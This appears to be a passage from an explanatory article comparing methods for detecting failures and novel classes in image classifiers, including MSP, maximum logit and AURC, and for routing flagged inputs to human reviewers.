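| Image | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, labelled correctly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cat, labelled correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dog, labelled "cat" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For new-class detection, the wolf should score higher than each of the other three images. A orders two of these three pairs correctly (67%), and B orders all three correctly (100%). For failure detection, the dog and the wolf should both score higher than the ship and the cat. A orders all four of these pairs correctly (100%), and B orders three correctly (75%).

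MSP tends to behave like A because it falls when the label is uncertain, as with the photograph of a cat beside a dog. Maximum logit may not fall in such cases, since it is 9 both for three-class logits of (9, 9, 0) and for an unmistakable dog with logits of (9, 0, 0).

Averly and Chao found that MSP was the best of five scores at catching misclassified ImageNet photographs with every network they tried, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers under changed conditions. No score was clearly best on new classes. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* familiar images, instead of 95% of all familiar images, every score caught more new classes. MSP improved the most, reaching about the same level as the others. Part of MSP's disadvantage in ordinary tests therefore comes from the requirement to accept images that the classifier gets wrong.

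Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on small images and found that adding ReAct to MSP or to energy helped most clearly when they tested how well the monitors caught errors. Yang and colleagues are therefore putting it a little too strongly when they call it a unanimous finding that no modern detector beats MSP at failure detection.

### Scoring the classifier and detector together

An AUROC for failures can be misleading when a method changes the classifier itself, because a method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises the AUROC. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a detector ranks four images from most to least confident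 and the classifier gets only the third one wrong. The error rate is 0 after accepting one or two images, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, which averages 14.6%. The average would be 6.3% if the mistake came last, and 0 if there were no mistakes.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several fields on ordinary images, changed conditions and new classes. None beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. These are results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-100 as the known data (AURC in percent, lower is better):

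| Test inputs | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen kinds of object within known broad classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance is ahead only on some of the new classes. The new-class rows leave out misclassified images from familiar classes, so how a detector treats them can't affect the comparison in those rows.

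Jaeger and colleagues also found that the usual practice of storing probabilities with 32 bits can understate MSP's performance. Probabilities very close to 1 get rounded to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among confident predictions. With a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for detecting failures from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Wang and colleagues' outlier-aware accuracy also takes the classifier into account, and it measures robustness to changed conditions and detection together. At a given threshold, it is the share of test inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly, plus the share that come from the shifted or novel set, that the classifier would get wrong, and that the detector flags.

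Take 100 ordinary photographs, of which the classifier labels 90 correctly, and 100 blurred ones, of which it labels 60 correctly. These outcomes are possible:

- With no detector, the outlier-aware accuracy is $(90+60)/200 = 75\%$.
- A detector that flags every blurred photograph and nothing else gets $(90+40)/200 = 65\%$.
- A detector that accepts 85 of the 90 and 50 of the 60, and flags 30 of the 40 misread blurred photographs, gets $(85+50+30)/200 = 82.5\%$.

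In this example, a detector that identifies blurred images perfectly does worse than no detector at all. Flagging an input from a new class always improves a detector's score, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for that input.

In Wang and colleagues' large-scale tests, MSP scores 0.661 and maximum logit 0.658 when averaged over thresholds, although maximum logit has the higher average AUROC (79.3% against 78.1%). The 0.003 difference is too small to favor either method, and the averages over thresholds include some that nobody would use.

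### Handing flagged inputs to a person

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, and sends everything it flags to a person. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and misses 60% of novel ones. These figures are illustrative, but the miss rate is realistic. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of novel images at the same 95% setting. MSP missed 66.5% of the novel images on average, and the other logit-based scores missed more than 60%.

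The person receives 535 inputs, of which 495 are false alarms (5% of 9,900) and 40 are novel. The other 60 novel inputs go through with a wrong label.

How near the novel inputs are changes the catches and misses but not the false alarms, because the familiar inputs alone fix the threshold. The middle two rows of this table use the miss rates that Li and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 with maximum logit, and the last row is hypothetical:

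| Novel inputs | Missed (%) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are novel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 60 | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-OOD, mostly near | 80 | 20 | 80 | 495 | 3.9 |
| Textures, far | 54 | 46 | 54 | 495 | 8.5 |
| Very far | 1 | 99 | 1 | 495 | 16.7 |

The Textures figure probably overstates the misses, since about a quarter of those images show known classes. Even when the detector catches almost every novel input, five alarms in six are false. If very far inputs have scores well separated from those of familiar inputs, the operator can set the threshold to accept 99.5% of familiar inputs, which cuts the false alarms to about 50 while still catching most of the novel inputs. With near inputs, the same change would miss many of the few novel inputs the detector had been catching.

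More of the flags are useful if the aim is to catch errors. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on familiar inputs, so it misclassifies 990 of them, and 300 of the 495 "false alarms" are among those errors. Then 340 of the 535 flagged inputs, or 64%, were worth a person's time. The system still misses 750 errors, only 60 of which involve new classes.

A perfect new-class detector would flag this system's 100 novel inputs but miss the other 990 errors, which are 91% of the total. Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors, which missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the new-class tests. Those tests add whole datasets of novel images to the familiar ones, so new classes cause most of the errors. The share missed can be far higher where novel inputs are rare.

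### Matching the aim to the use

Failure detection suits systems in which wrong answers cause the harm and a person or a fallback can take over. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, adopts Guérin and colleagues' distinction and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. The paper widens the definition of a model's scope to cover the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

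Yang and colleagues argue, against the case for failure detection, that new-class detection still matters for collecting data and for systems that keep learning. A biologist who wants pictures of an unlisted plankton species has no use for 300 misclassified photographs of listed ones. For this purpose, it helps that maximum logit tends to treat a misclassified familiar image as familiar. The target also stays fixed when the network changes, because an unlisted species remains new until someone adds it to the list, whereas a better classifier makes different errors.

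Flagging every changed input is harder to justify as a permanent policy. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that works on images from another hospital than one that merely reports them as different. They add that designers build networks to give the same answer under such changes, so a network's predictions are a poor signal that the input has changed. Averly and Chao's results are consistent with this. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R renditions with the standard ResNet-50 and 92.3% with the more robust CLIP model.

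A warning about changed conditions can still help the person who maintains the system, who may need to clean a lens or retrain the model for a new scanner. A maintainer needs to know about a run of images more than about any single one. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that suits this purpose, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Applying it requires correct labels for at least a sample of recent images.

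Some systems need more than one of these signals. Averly and Chao suggest combining MSP with another detector. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats failure prediction and OOD detection as complementary, and introduces SURE+, a classifier that draws on methods from both. A plankton monitor could send low-confidence images to a technician for correction and use a separate score to pick candidates for new species. The threshold for each queue could then be set by how many images its reader can check.
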